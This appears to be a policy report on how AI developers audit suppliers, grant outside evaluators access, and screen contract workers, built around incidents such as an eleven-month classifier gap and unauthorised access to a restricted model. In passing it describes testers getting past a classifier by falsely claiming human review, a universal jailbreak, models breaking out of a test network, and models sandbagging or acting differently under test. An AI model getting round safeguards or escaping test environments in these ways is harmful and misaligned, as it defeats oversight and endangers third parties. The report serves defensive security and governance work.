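| AAL-1, a few weeks | Several versions of a model through an API, with classifiers on or off; a few internal documents | The auditor's own tests; interviews with key staff | Most of the company's statements | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, months | Some of the model's internal workings; samples of logs; incident history; staff in several departments | Repeats of some of the company's own tests; records of actual decisions | That the samples are representative and nobody is actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more |
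| AAL-3, several years | All models, systems and relevant staff | Continuous monitoring; review of major decisions as they happen | That the monitoring itself works | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, continuous | As above, plus the hardware, tamper-evident logs and unannounced inspections | Checks by several independent teams, on the assumption that the company may cheat | That no one has found a wholly new way to evade the checks | Several million dollars a year |

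Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They consider AAL-3 very difficult today and AAL-4 infeasible.

A first-level audit of a testing firm would add little assurance that its networks were isolated, because the auditor would mostly take the firm's word for it. A second-level auditor would test some of the connections, and a third-level auditor would have a live view of all of them. A million dollars is a lot for a firm of Irregular's size, but its clients all depend on the same environment, so they could share one audit.

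An audit can also mislead even when all its findings are correct. The auditor may examine the most visible or best-behaved system and miss a riskier one, which could easily happen at a supplier that runs separate environments for several clients. Someone may also change the configuration after the auditor leaves. The proposal's remedy is to attach conditions to each finding and automatically withdraw the finding when they no longer hold. For a test network, the finding could lapse whenever anyone changes the firewall rules. Auditors should also draw an unfavourable conclusion if a company refuses access without a good reason.

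### Using internal audit on suppliers

A developer can also use its internal audit team, which checks how well the company controls its risks and reports directly to the board. Gomez and colleagues, writing about audits of a developer's own controls, set out four design choices: what to audit, who does it, how often, and what information the auditors see. When the team audits a supplier, it can do only what the contract allows, so the developer has to make these choices before it signs.

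Audits can examine the model, the technical systems around it, or governance, meaning who makes and oversees decisions. Governance audits are the cheapest and their findings stay valid the longest, but they can miss failures in practice. The credit-reporting firm Equifax had documented its risks and incident procedures, yet it left known software flaws unpatched, and attackers exploited them in 2017. A developer auditing a testing firm or a cloud host should therefore spend most of its effort on the technical systems.

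The auditors can be employees, an outside firm or a mix of both. Gomez and colleagues prefer a chief audit executive inside the company who brings in specialists when needed. This arrangement also suits supplier audits, because a fully outsourced audit would give another firm access to the developer's secrets. Employees who chose a supplier or recently helped design its controls shouldn't audit it.

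Companies usually audit high-risk areas once a year. This is probably enough for a supplier's governance and hiring checks, but too slow for its test networks. A rapid review after an incident takes six to eight weeks, about half the average gap of 110 days between major model releases that Gomez and colleagues cite. An engineer can change a test network in a minute, so only continuous auditing, in which software checks controls automatically, is fast enough.

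The information ranges from organisation charts and written procedures to interviews, incident records, system logs and code. An auditor who can't see the technical material can offer only limited assurance. A supplier that serves several developers has a fair reason to be reluctant to show it, since its logs may contain answers from a competitor's unreleased models. OpenAI's general terms require suppliers to keep its data separate from other customers' data, which makes it easier to show an auditor only one client's records. For the most sensitive material, Gomez and colleagues suggest a clean room, a locked-down environment where auditors can read files but not copy them.

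### Paperwork and continuous checks

A common objection to audits is that companies learn to satisfy the checklist instead of reducing the risk. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this danger and add that standards usually take years to update, while AI capabilities change within months. OpenAI seems to share the concern about checklists. In a repost of one of its job advertisements, the company asks for supplier assessments ["moving beyond questionnaires and attestations"](OpenAI).

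The usual proposal is to supplement the documents with continuous technical checks. Gomez and colleagues expect these checks to reveal problems almost as they happen and to spare staff repeated requests for records. But the checks are expensive to build, need skills that many audit teams lack, and collect large amounts of sensitive data. Someone also has to verify that the software running them works correctly.

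The two incidents that OpenAI disclosed on 4 August 2026 suggest that developers need both automated checks and a person to review the test plan. At Irregular, an automated check that tried to reach the internet would probably have exposed the fault. The same check would not have helped at UK AISI, because the institute had deliberately left internet access on so that the models could download tools. Its security monitoring detected unusual data transfers three days after the evaluation began, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. But UK AISI thinks that unclear instructions about internet use may have contributed to the incident, and a person reading the test plan beforehand was more likely to notice that than any automated check. The contract can provide for both safeguards by giving the client the test plan in advance, the results of the automated checks, and the right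 to stop the test if either reveals a problem.

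## Setting what outside evaluators may see and use

An outside evaluator's findings about a model depend on what the developer lets it see and use. An evaluator with too little access can miss a danger. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) add in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that rushed evaluators can overstate a danger because they have no time to rerun a doubtful test.

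More access creates more routes to theft, leaks and misuse. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), written for the British defence think tank RUSI, gives the example of Meta's LLaMA. Meta sent the model to approved outside researchers in February 2023, and the weights soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. The newsletter article *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a case from April 2026 in which an unauthorised group reportedly reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access. Even an honest evaluator that works for several developers may carry know-how from one to another without meaning to.

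### The three dimensions of access

Charnock and colleagues published their taxonomy of outside evaluators' access in January 2026 because developers, evaluators and regulators had no common way to describe that access. The taxonomy has three dimensions: access to the model, information about the model, and time.

At the lowest level of access, an evaluator can't use the model before release and can test only the public product, whose safeguards may hide what the model can do. With black-box access, the evaluator sends prompts to the unreleased model and reads its answers. Black-box access can also include the chain of thought (the model's written reasoning), checkpoints (versions saved during training) and a helpful-only version, which the developer hasn't trained to refuse harmful requests.

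Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's workings. The evaluator may see log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each piece of text, or may fine-tune the model (train it further) on data the evaluator supplies. White-box access adds the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) and gradients, which show how small changes to the weights would change its output.

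Black-box testing is limited mainly because nobody can try every prompt. Even with the right prompt, an evaluator may miss a rare answer. If a model gives a certain dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts, an evaluator who samples 1,000 answers has a 37% chance (0.999 to the power of 1,000) of never seeing it. With log-probabilities, the evaluator can calculate how likely that answer is without waiting for it to appear. But log-probabilities can also reveal the model's size and parts of its design, and an attacker with activations and gradients might be able to reconstruct some of the weights. Developers can reduce this risk by offering this access through an API, so that the weights never leave their servers.

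The second dimension, information, covers the model's training data, deployment, internal tests and safety measures. For each, the developer's disclosure can be minimal, substantial or comprehensive. For internal tests, minimal disclosure might be a statement that the evaluator's findings did not contradict the developer's own, which is what OpenAI told METR. With comprehensive disclosure, the evaluator can read full reports and transcripts to see whether a low score came from a weak model or a badly run test.

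Time is often the scarcest of the three. Outside evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Evaluators with three weeks or less mostly have to use existing tests and tend to find only obvious problems. But a longer evaluation can delay a release, and the developer may change the model so much during it that the results no longer apply.

Giving evaluators more of one thing, such as information, only partly makes up for limits on another, such as time or model access. An evaluator with one week can't make use of thousands of pages of documents, and one who can only prompt the model will find it very hard to detect a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers), even with the full training data.

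### Access levels AL1, AL2 and AL3

Charnock and colleagues combine the three dimensions into three levels. The last row of the table is partly inference.

| | AL1 | AL2: all of AL1, plus | AL3: all of AL2, plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Prompts and answers; checkpoints; helpful-only versions; chain of thought; classifiers on or off | Fine-tuning; control over how the model picks its words; log-probabilities; classifier responses | Activations and gradients; fine-tuning towards a goal the evaluator defines; direct access to the classifiers |
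| Training data | Topics included and excluded; intended behaviour; areas that safety training covered | Nothing more | Detailed contents, and how the developer selected and filtered them |
| Deployment | Standing instructions; tools and permissions | Non-public tool settings | Design of the software that lets the model act as an agent |
| Internal tests | Statements about the tests and results | Detailed methods | Full reports and transcripts |
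| Safety measures | List of measures; design and performance of filters | Nothing more | Filter thresholds; safety training data; staff access rules |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Can establish | Obvious dangers and weaknesses | A more reliable estimate of capability; how safeguards hold up under targeted attack | Probably the most accurate estimate of risk; whether the developer's reported results are sound |
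| Cannot establish | That a danger is absent because no prompt revealed it | Whether the developer's reports match its raw results; behaviour visible only in the model's internals | That no dangerous capability remains |

AL1 might suit a minor update or a low-risk model, and AL2 a release with a significant jump in capability. AL3 is for models whose release depends on the evaluation, or for cases where privacy technology makes white-box access safe. Charnock and colleagues describe AL1 evaluators as short of time and AL2 evaluators as having longer, yet they give both the same minimum time. A developer can mix levels, for example by combining AL2 model access with AL1 information.

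### The match with the EU Code of Practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define this in detail. It accepts three standards, which Charnock and colleagues match to their access levels: "best practice" to AL1, "the state of the art" to AL2 and "more innovative" methods to AL3. They regard AL1 as the minimum under the Code. Under the Code, 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

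Other parts of the match rest on interpretation. The Code explicitly requires access to the least-protected versions of a model, and to their chains of thought, for monitoring after release. Charnock and colleagues infer that evaluators should get the same access before release because the costs and security risks are similar, but a developer could dispute this. They place AL2 at the state of the art because companies have already offered fine-tuning, log-probabilities and control over sampling, though no single evaluation among their examples had all three. When they wrote, no outside evaluator had tried white-box methods on a closed frontier model.

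They acknowledge that the Code is open to interpretation, that they had only public information about access, and that following best practice doesn't guarantee compliance.

### Why evaluators get models with safeguards off

If a model refuses to write an attack program, the evaluator cannot tell whether it could have written one. A criminal who later found a jailbreak or stole the weights could get past the refusal and use whatever capability the model has. Evaluators therefore often need a helpful-only version of the model, which lacks the trained refusals, and need the classifiers, which are separate filters around the model, switched off. If only one of these safeguards is removed, the other can still hide what the model can do.

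Evaluators also use weakened versions to test the safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), government testers received versions that ranged from unprotected to fully safeguarded. They could develop an attack on the unprotected model, then adapt it to each added layer of defence. The helpful-only versions also gave them a standard for scoring how harmful an answer was.

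Once the safeguards are off, protection depends on the people and systems around the model. The developer can keep the weights on its own servers, log every request, limit who has a key and for how long, and bind the evaluator by contract. The test network must also isolate the model from outside systems. None of these measures stops an authorised evaluator from asking for help with a real attack, though logs make such misuse easier to catch.

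### RUSI's work on secure access

Hurel and colleagues tried to work out which kinds of access create which risks. They drew on three workshops in late 2025 and on 39 experts, including Omer Nevo of Irregular. Google supported the project. The ratings are mostly expert judgement, and the report calls them indicative.

The report covers seven risks: theft of the model, theft of enough know-how to build a similar one, tampering with the model, jailbreaks, accidental exposure, stolen credentials, and access that stays open after the work ends. It rates each type of access as a high, medium or low contributor to each risk. A high rating means the attack would be much harder without that access.

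Hurel and colleagues' main finding is that every type of access carries some risk, so even black-box testing needs security. Someone who can only send prompts might still collect enough answers to train a partial copy of the model. The most dangerous type of access is the ability to change a model's internals, which they rate as high risk for tampering, jailbreaks, weaponisation and lingering access. Stolen credentials and forgotten accounts make almost every other risk worse, so they consider good management of keys and accounts essential for every test.

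They call prompting and evaluation results the least risky types of access overall. Their own ratings only partly support this, because both are rated high on at least one risk, while access to configuration settings is rated high on none.

Most of the technical controls that Hurel and colleagues recommend are the developer's responsibility, including secure hardware for any work with model weights, environments that block downloads, and credentials that expire automatically. Developers and evaluators share most of the procedural and contractual work, such as logging sessions, reporting breaches and closing accounts. Hurel and colleagues also want a security assessment of each evaluator before it gets access. For the industry, they recommend common terms for access, shared security standards, and a collection of real incidents to test and correct the ratings.

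The RUSI report's table of controls has no row for tampering, although the report rates the ability to change a model as the greatest danger. The report also adopts the names AL1 to AL3 but defines the levels differently. Charnock and colleagues put the raw chain of thought and the model's standing instructions in AL1, while RUSI puts both in AL2. A contract that promised "AL1 access" could therefore mean two different things, so it should list each item the evaluator may access.

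The report also focuses on what people do with access and leaves aside models that misbehave on their own. It came out in May 2026, the same month that models broke into real companies' systems from Irregular's test environment. Its controls would help against a thief or a careless evaluator, but would do little to stop a model from attacking other systems during a test.

### Access for government institutes

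The RUSI framework doesn't cover government regulators. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a separate RUSI commentary, treats access by governments, independent evaluators and cyber defenders as three distinct questions, which developers have handled differently.

Anthropic's account from September 2025 is one of the more detailed descriptions of what government institutes receive. Anthropic gave CAISI and UK AISI early versions of its classifiers, descriptions of how the safeguards worked, lists of known weaknesses and the detailed content rules. The institutes could also see classifier scores, which show how close a prompt came to being blocked, and use them to adjust an attack step by step. This access goes beyond AL1 in the taxonomy and includes parts of AL2.

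With this access, testers found that they could get past an early classifier by falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the content. They also built a universal jailbreak, a method that works across many harmful requests, and Anthropic responded by restructuring its safeguards instead of fixing the single flaw. This is Anthropic's own account of a voluntary partnership, but the company has little reason to exaggerate its product's weaknesses.

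Evaluators with good access to safeguards may still not get enough time with each new model. Charnock and colleagues note that UK AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in the same month as its account of the partnership.

### The promise of embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to place independent evaluators inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI. The evaluators would watch training, talk to staff and study each company's decisions as well as its models.

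Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the case for embedding outside evaluators. A test of the finished model comes too late to catch dangers that arise while the developer is using the model internally. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, happened well before any final test. Many risks also depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which an outsider with an API key can't see. And a model may notice that it is being tested and behave differently. Apollo Research had an interest in the argument because it was working to become an embedded evaluator, but the Hugging Face example supports its point about timing well.

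Anthropic moved first, announcing on 15 October that METR had started work inside the company. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report, says that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks of the architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies. Even METR researchers on other Anthropic projects can't see the team's work.

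METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and company practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, and METR can publicly object to them without revealing the redacted material. According to NDTV, Anthropic and OpenAI had at first sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, so these terms are an improvement.

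Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators, and METR has the highest. Evaluators in the first tier investigate a narrow question and need approval to publish. Those in the second see more and have publication rights like METR's. NDTV reports that SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, has first-tier access and is checking what Anthropic's August risk report says about chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also mentions early talks with Hugging Face. Unlike AL1 to AL3, these tiers also set publication rights.

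Anthropic says that evaluators should be financially and operationally independent of the company they evaluate. Its choice of Accenture is hard to reconcile with this. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025.

OpenAI's agreements of 16 November are narrower. Mowshowitz quotes terms that give assessors "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each assessment needs. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards), and can set its own priorities only within that run. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against OpenAI's intentions and whether OpenAI would notice. Goodfire, which studies how models work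 internally, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz reasonably compares this to contract work.

OpenAI can ask for confidential information to be removed from Apollo Research's two public reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research can publish what OpenAI employees tell its evaluators only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo Research can say so.

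Evaluators who rely on interviews will also learn less if staff think that speaking candidly could get them fired. Before the agreements, OpenAI had dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), apparently a repost of a CNBC report. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this account.

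By late November 2026, Anthropic had largely kept its promise with one evaluator and OpenAI had begun a more limited pilot, both under voluntary arrangements.

### A worked example: testing cyber capability before release

Suppose a developer expects its next model to be much better at hacking than its last one. It wants an outside firm to test whether the model could break into a defended company network without human help, and whether its safeguards would stop a customer from using it that way. The figures below are illustrative.

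| Phase | Business days | Version of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Set up and debug the tests | 5 | An older model, already public |
| Measure capability | 15 | Helpful-only version, classifiers off |
| Attack the safeguards | 5 | Planned release version, classifiers on |
| Repeat the most important tests | 5 | Final version |

**Access level.** The developer should start from AL2, because it expects a large jump in capability. The evaluators need to read the chain of thought and fine-tune the model to check whether it is deliberately underperforming, and they need classifier scores to attack the safeguards efficiently. They don't need log-probabilities, which are little help in predicting whether a hacking attempt of several thousand steps will succeed and could expose the model's design. AL3 would reveal more about a model that hides its abilities, so if the decision to release depends on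 a low score, the developer should add some white-box tests on its own premises.

**Duration.** The schedule allows 30 business days, more than the Code's 20, because the tests need many runs. A model that succeeds at a task 10% of the time has a 35% chance of failing ten attempts in a row, but a 4% chance of failing 30 in a row. Forty tasks with 30 attempts each make 1,200 runs. At six hours per run and 20 runs at a time, they take 360 hours, or 15 days around the clock. The 15 business days for this phase span about three calendar weeks, which leaves some time for failed runs. The last phase is included because the developer may have changed the model since the main tests.

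**Staff.** Six named evaluators would be enough: four hacking specialists, one person skilled at getting the best performance out of models, and one security lead who runs no tests and so can challenge the others. None of them should work for a competing developer during the project. The developer should provide a liaison to answer questions, so that evaluators don't lose days of testing, and an engineer on every shift with the authority to stop a run.

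The developer should run the model and the test network on its own machines and confirm before each phase that the network is sealed. It should do the fine-tuning itself, on a separate copy that it deletes afterwards, so that no change can reach the release version. Each evaluator should get a personal key that requires a hardware login, has a spending limit and expires at the end of each phase. A spending limit would have reduced METR's loss from its stolen API key. Working attack programs should stay in an environment that blocks downloads.

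**Publication.** The contract should let the evaluators publish their conclusions without the developer's approval, redacting only details that would help an attacker or reveal trade secrets. Their report should state which versions they tested, for how long, and what the developer withheld. Without this information, a reader can't tell whether a low score means the model is weak or the evaluators saw too little of it.

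## Screening and limiting contract workers

A developer can vet half a dozen outside evaluators individually, but human feedback takes far more people. About 50,000 had access to Anthropic's human-feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The outside firms that supplied these workers, rather than Anthropic, vetted them.

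During those eleven months, the classifiers that should have blocked help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms. A few contract workers also misused an API key to reach models outside their assigned work, including Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking ability. In April 2026 the press reported that an unauthorised group was using the same model, and linked this to a data theft at Mercor, a firm that recruits people to give feedback to AI models.

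### How human-feedback work is organised

The developer decides what feedback it needs and hires a labelling firm to recruit, check and pay the workers. The workers log in to a platform that shows them their tasks and sends their answers to the developer. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* lists human annotation among Anthropic's sources of training data, along with web crawling, licensing and model-generated data.

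In the simplest task, a worker reads a question and two saved answers and picks the better one. The developer uses many such choices to train a reward model to predict which answer people would prefer, then trains the main model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The worker needs no connection to a live model.

In an open conversation, the worker writes the messages, a live model replies, and the worker rates or corrects each reply. The developer learns how the model handles follow-up questions and requests nobody planned for, but the worker can ask about anything. The Next Web reports that the vast majority of workers on Anthropic's platforms could hold open conversations.

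Contract workers may rate a model that the public can't use yet. Ratings help most when they cover the model the developer is currently training, because an older model makes different mistakes. Some workers also need weaker safeguards, as outside evaluators do, because a classifier would block the answers they are meant to rate or look for. But most workers don't need this. Someone who rates recipes or computer code will rarely trigger a classifier for biological weapons, so the developer loses almost nothing by leaving it on.

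### Eleven months without biological classifiers

In May 2025, Anthropic deployed its first models with classifiers that block help with biological weapons, but until April 2026 those classifiers did not run on any traffic from the human-feedback platforms. Anthropic disclosed this gap on 14 August 2026 in its *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses whether its models could contribute to a catastrophe. The Next Web puts the affected traffic at around 133 million exchanges, which works out at roughly 2,700 per person and 400,000 a day.

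The cause was a flag, a setting in the platforms' traffic that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the record of anything the classifiers would have caught, so this traffic "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms". The conversations still existed, but nobody could find the dangerous ones without going through the raw transcripts.

This helps explain why the gap lasted so long. If the flag had switched off only the blocking, reviewers would have seen alerts from the platforms and could have asked why the model had answered. Because it also switched off the alerts, reviewers saw what they would have seen if no worker had asked a dangerous question.

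The lack of alerts was a sign that the classifiers might not be working. A working classifier screening 400,000 exchanges a day, including red-teaming, would be very unlikely to flag nothing for a month. When Anthropic later searched the same conversations, it found 1,197 high-risk transcripts, or about 110 a month, though the original classifiers might have flagged a different number.

Anthropic also had a vetting rule that could have limited the damage if applied to these workers. In 2025, Anthropic said it let some users work without the classifiers and manually vetted their organisation's legitimacy, compliance with its policies and information security. The plan dated from October 2024. Anthropic's online policy history (Anthropic, 2026) describes vetting as a "compensating control" for partners who need weaker safeguards.

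Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) listed this manual vetting among the company's protections. At the time, 50,000 contract workers still had, in effect, the same exemption without the vetting. Anthropic now writes that the report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". An auditor who checked only the approved exemptions would probably have missed the workers too.

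In February, Anthropic rated the risk that its models would help someone make a known type of chemical or biological weapon as "very low but not negligible", and it has since raised that rating to low. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the 11-month security gap after publishing the February report, but neither Clubic nor The Next Web explains why Anthropic was looking. The gap closed in the month that Anthropic learned of the API-key misuse, so one investigation may have led to the other, but this is a guess.

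### What the labelling firms' screening could not stop

Anthropic wrote that many of the firms "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors". CB-1 is the less demanding of Anthropic's two categories of chemical and biological threat, and covers individuals or small groups with limited resources who try to get a known type of weapon. The Next Web also reports that Anthropic said in a footnote that a threat actor could probably have got a job at one of the firms before April 2026. A red-teaming role would have been enough, and would also have been good cover because making dangerous requests is part of the job.

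Ordinary background checks are poorly suited to this threat because someone planning a first attack may have no criminal record. Remote hiring also makes it harder to verify a worker's identity. Anthropic (2025) found that North Korean operatives had used Claude to fraudulently get and keep remote IT jobs. A labelling firm that never meets its workers has the same problem.

The number of workers matters as much as the quality of the checks. Suppose, with invented figures, one applicant in 10,000 wants to misuse the model and screening catches 80% of such people. Among 50,000 applicants there would be about five, and the chance that at least one gets through would be 67% (1 − 0.8⁵). If better screening caught 95%, the chance would still be 23%.

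Now suppose the developer keeps the 80% screening but gives only 500 people access without classifiers. The chance that one of them is dangerous falls to about 1%. The real figure would be higher, because a malicious applicant would aim for those jobs. But the developer could vet 500 people itself, which it could hardly do for 50,000.

### What the review of past conversations can show

After finding the gap, Anthropic used its model Claude Sonnet 5 to check every message sent through the platforms during the period and flag harmful biological content. Staff then narrowed down the results.

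| Group of transcripts | Number | What Anthropic's staff read |
|---|---|---|
| All that Claude Sonnet 5 flagged as high risk | 1,197 | See below |
| From Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure | 757 | No reading reported |
| From deliberate red-teaming by others | 378 | A random 30 |
| All the rest | 62 | All 62 |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations were potentially dual-use, meaning the information could be used for research or to make a weapon. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk.

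The review is good evidence against widespread misuse, but much weaker evidence that nobody misused the model at all. If Claude Sonnet 5 recognised nine out of ten malicious conversations and its misses were independent, it would have a one in ten billion chance of missing all of ten malicious conversations, but a one in ten chance of missing the only one. According to The Next Web, the review covered what people typed, so it might have missed a harmless-looking question that drew a dangerous answer.

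The red-teaming transcripts are the weakest part. Clubic attributes them to internal teams, but the count had already excluded Anthropic's own teams, and the footnote implies that the labelling firms hired red-teamers too. Staff read only 30 of the 378 transcripts. If one of the 378 came from a malicious worker, there was an 8% chance that it was in the sample. If ten did, there was a 57% chance that the sample included at least one. Staff might not have recognised a malicious transcript even if they read it, because an honest red-teamer could have typed the same words.

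Anthropic also notes that most of the conversations were short, and argues that real progress towards a biological weapon takes weeks of sustained work with a model. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi (2026), disputes this in *Anthropic Risk Report*, pointing out that a group may be stuck on one problem that a single conversation could solve. That seems right for a group that already has most of the skills it needs, but a beginner would need help at every stage.

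Even if Anthropic is right about sustained work, the most useful review would follow each worker over time. A person could spread a project over 50 short conversations, none of them alarming alone. Anthropic likewise argues for storing customers' data for 30 days because harmful projects may show up only across many requests, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The published accounts describe a search of transcripts but don't mention looking for patterns across one worker's history.

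The company that made the mistake also did the review, using its own model. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has powers over the company's governance, can request an external review of the risk reports but had not done so by August. SecureBio checked the August report later.

No review of these transcripts could rule out similar mistakes elsewhere, and Anthropic acknowledges that the discovery points to "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". It says it published the failure partly so that other developers would check for the same gap. The Next Web noted in August that no competitor had published anything comparable. Competitors may not have the gap, may not have checked for it, or may have found it without disclosing it.

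### The API key and the Mythos reports

The API-key misuse also took place on the human-feedback platforms. In April 2026, after an outside tip, Anthropic confirmed that a few contract workers at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to get an API key and used it to reach models outside their assigned work. The route stayed open for several weeks and gave access to Mythos Preview for about two of them. The model ran there without classifiers that block biological content. Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day.

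According to rud.is, the workers' access ran through the labelling firms' environment, separate from the API that customers use. The workers had no access to model weights, customer data or Anthropic's core networks.

Mowshowitz thinks it unlikely that anyone used the access for biological weapons. He worries more about distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers. Anthropic considers a distillation attack successful if it collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and the copying model really improves. Collecting 10,000 transcripts in two weeks would take about 700 a day. A script could do that, but the volume should be obvious in the logs.

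The workers' route was open for longer than they had access to Mythos Preview, so the key probably gained access to the new model automatically when Anthropic made it available, which would be a further weakness. If the key had worked only for models on an approved list, the workers could still have misused it, but not to reach Mythos Preview.

The press reports began with Bloomberg on 21 April 2026. According to The Next Web's summary of them, a small group in a private Discord chat for people who track unreleased models had gained access to Mythos Preview. The group got in on the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, its programme for using the model to secure critical software. It had guessed the model's web address from the pattern of Anthropic's other addresses.

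A guessed address shouldn't be enough to get in, because the server should still require proof of identity. It probably matters more that one person involved worked for an Anthropic contractor. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that this worker used their own access to get in and then let others in. *TechRound interviews Secure.com CEO on the future of AI security*, which a security company published, includes the claim that the group used shared accounts and API keys belonging to authorised contractors. This claim is second-hand, but it would explain why guessing the address was enough.

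The group reportedly gave the model only simple tasks, such as building websites, and avoided hacking-related tasks so that Anthropic wouldn't notice. A source told Bloomberg that the members were curious and meant no harm. Anthropic said it was investigating a claim of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" and had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems (Jungco, 2026, *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*).

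The Risk Report and the press may describe the same event.

| | Press reports, April 2026 | Risk Report, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who | An online group; one person worked for a contractor | A few contract workers at data-labelling firms |
| How they got in | A guessed address; reportedly shared accounts and API keys | A flaw in a data-collection platform, which gave them an API key |
| Route | A supplier's environment | A supplier's environment |
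| Time with Mythos Preview | From the announcement in April until about 21 April | About two weeks |
| How Anthropic learned of it | Anthropic referred to "a report" | An outside tip |

The two accounts match on the model, the month and the type of route, and a journalist's enquiry could count as an outside tip. But the accounts differ on who was involved and how those people got in. The Next Web covered both stories without connecting them, and rud.is and Mowshowitz don't connect them either. Until Anthropic clarifies this, it is unclear whether there was one breach of access to Mythos Preview or two.

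### Mercor and LiteLLM

Tom's Hardware reports that the Discord group learned Anthropic's naming patterns from data stolen from Mercor. Anthropic's April statement mentions only a supplier's environment and doesn't confirm the link to Mercor.

The attackers reached Mercor through LiteLLM, open-source software that lets programs send requests to models from many developers. For a Mercor client such as Meta, LiteLLM was a fourth party, or a supplier's supplier. The most detailed account of the break-in is Breached.company's blog post *Mythos Inside*, but it doesn't provide enough evidence to confirm its details. According to the post, the attack took four steps.

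1. A group known as TeamPCP tampered with Trivy, a tool that scans software for security flaws, by exploiting a mistake in how its makers had automated their work.
2. When LiteLLM's own systems ran the tampered scanner, the attackers obtained the token that LiteLLM's makers used to publish new versions.
3. They published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, which stayed online for about 40 minutes.
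4. A second group, Lapsus$, used the compromise to break into Mercor. Tom's Hardware says that Lapsus$ had chosen Mercor deliberately.

Tom's Hardware, citing TechCrunch, also reports an allegation that LiteLLM had relied on fake security credentials from a company called Delve. If true, this might explain why clients trusted LiteLLM, but fake credentials alone would not have given attackers access.

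The attackers allegedly took about four terabytes of data, including profiles and personal information of people who had applied for work through Mercor. Mercor also handles data for AI developers, and it is unclear how much of that the attackers took. Meta paused its contracts with Mercor, other clients were reconsidering theirs, and Mercor faced several class-action lawsuits over the personal information.

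The breach also shows a risk of stricter screening. A labelling firm that checks passports and criminal records for thousands of people accumulates documents that thieves want. An impostor could use stolen identity documents to pass another firm's checks. Firms should therefore record that a worker passed a check and the date, and delete the documents as soon as the law allows.

### Matching checks and limits to the work

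Anthropic already matches its checks on some customers to the access they receive. Its three-tier Cyber Verification Program gives approved security professionals access to advanced hacking capabilities with fewer blocking classifiers. Developers could do the same for contract workers. The arrangement below is a recommendation based on the failures in this section and does not describe any developer's published practice.

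| Work | Model and safeguards | Who checks the worker | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between saved answers | No live model | The labelling firm, with the developer auditing a sample | The worker sees only assigned tasks and has no API key |
| Open conversation | Live model, all classifiers on | The labelling firm, to the developer's standard, with repeat identity checks | Personal login, one model, a daily message limit |
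| Red-teaming on dangerous subjects | Live model, only the relevant classifiers off | The developer, person by person | Access ends with the project; staff read a sample of every worker's conversations |

Contract workers should have open-ended conversations with a model only when the task requires it. Saved answers can't replace every live conversation, because a developer also needs to know how its model handles long and unpredictable exchanges. But the developer should have to justify each project that uses live conversations. Most workers on Anthropic's platforms had live conversations.

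**Safeguards should be on by default.** A classifier should be turned off for a worker only if someone has approved that worker for that project, and the approval should expire. The settings for blocking and logging should be separate, so that one mistake can't disable both. The developer can also test the whole route every day by sending a harmless message that the classifier is set to catch. If the system doesn't both block and log it, an engineer gets an alert. A test like this on the human-feedback platforms would probably have exposed Anthropic's gap on the first day.

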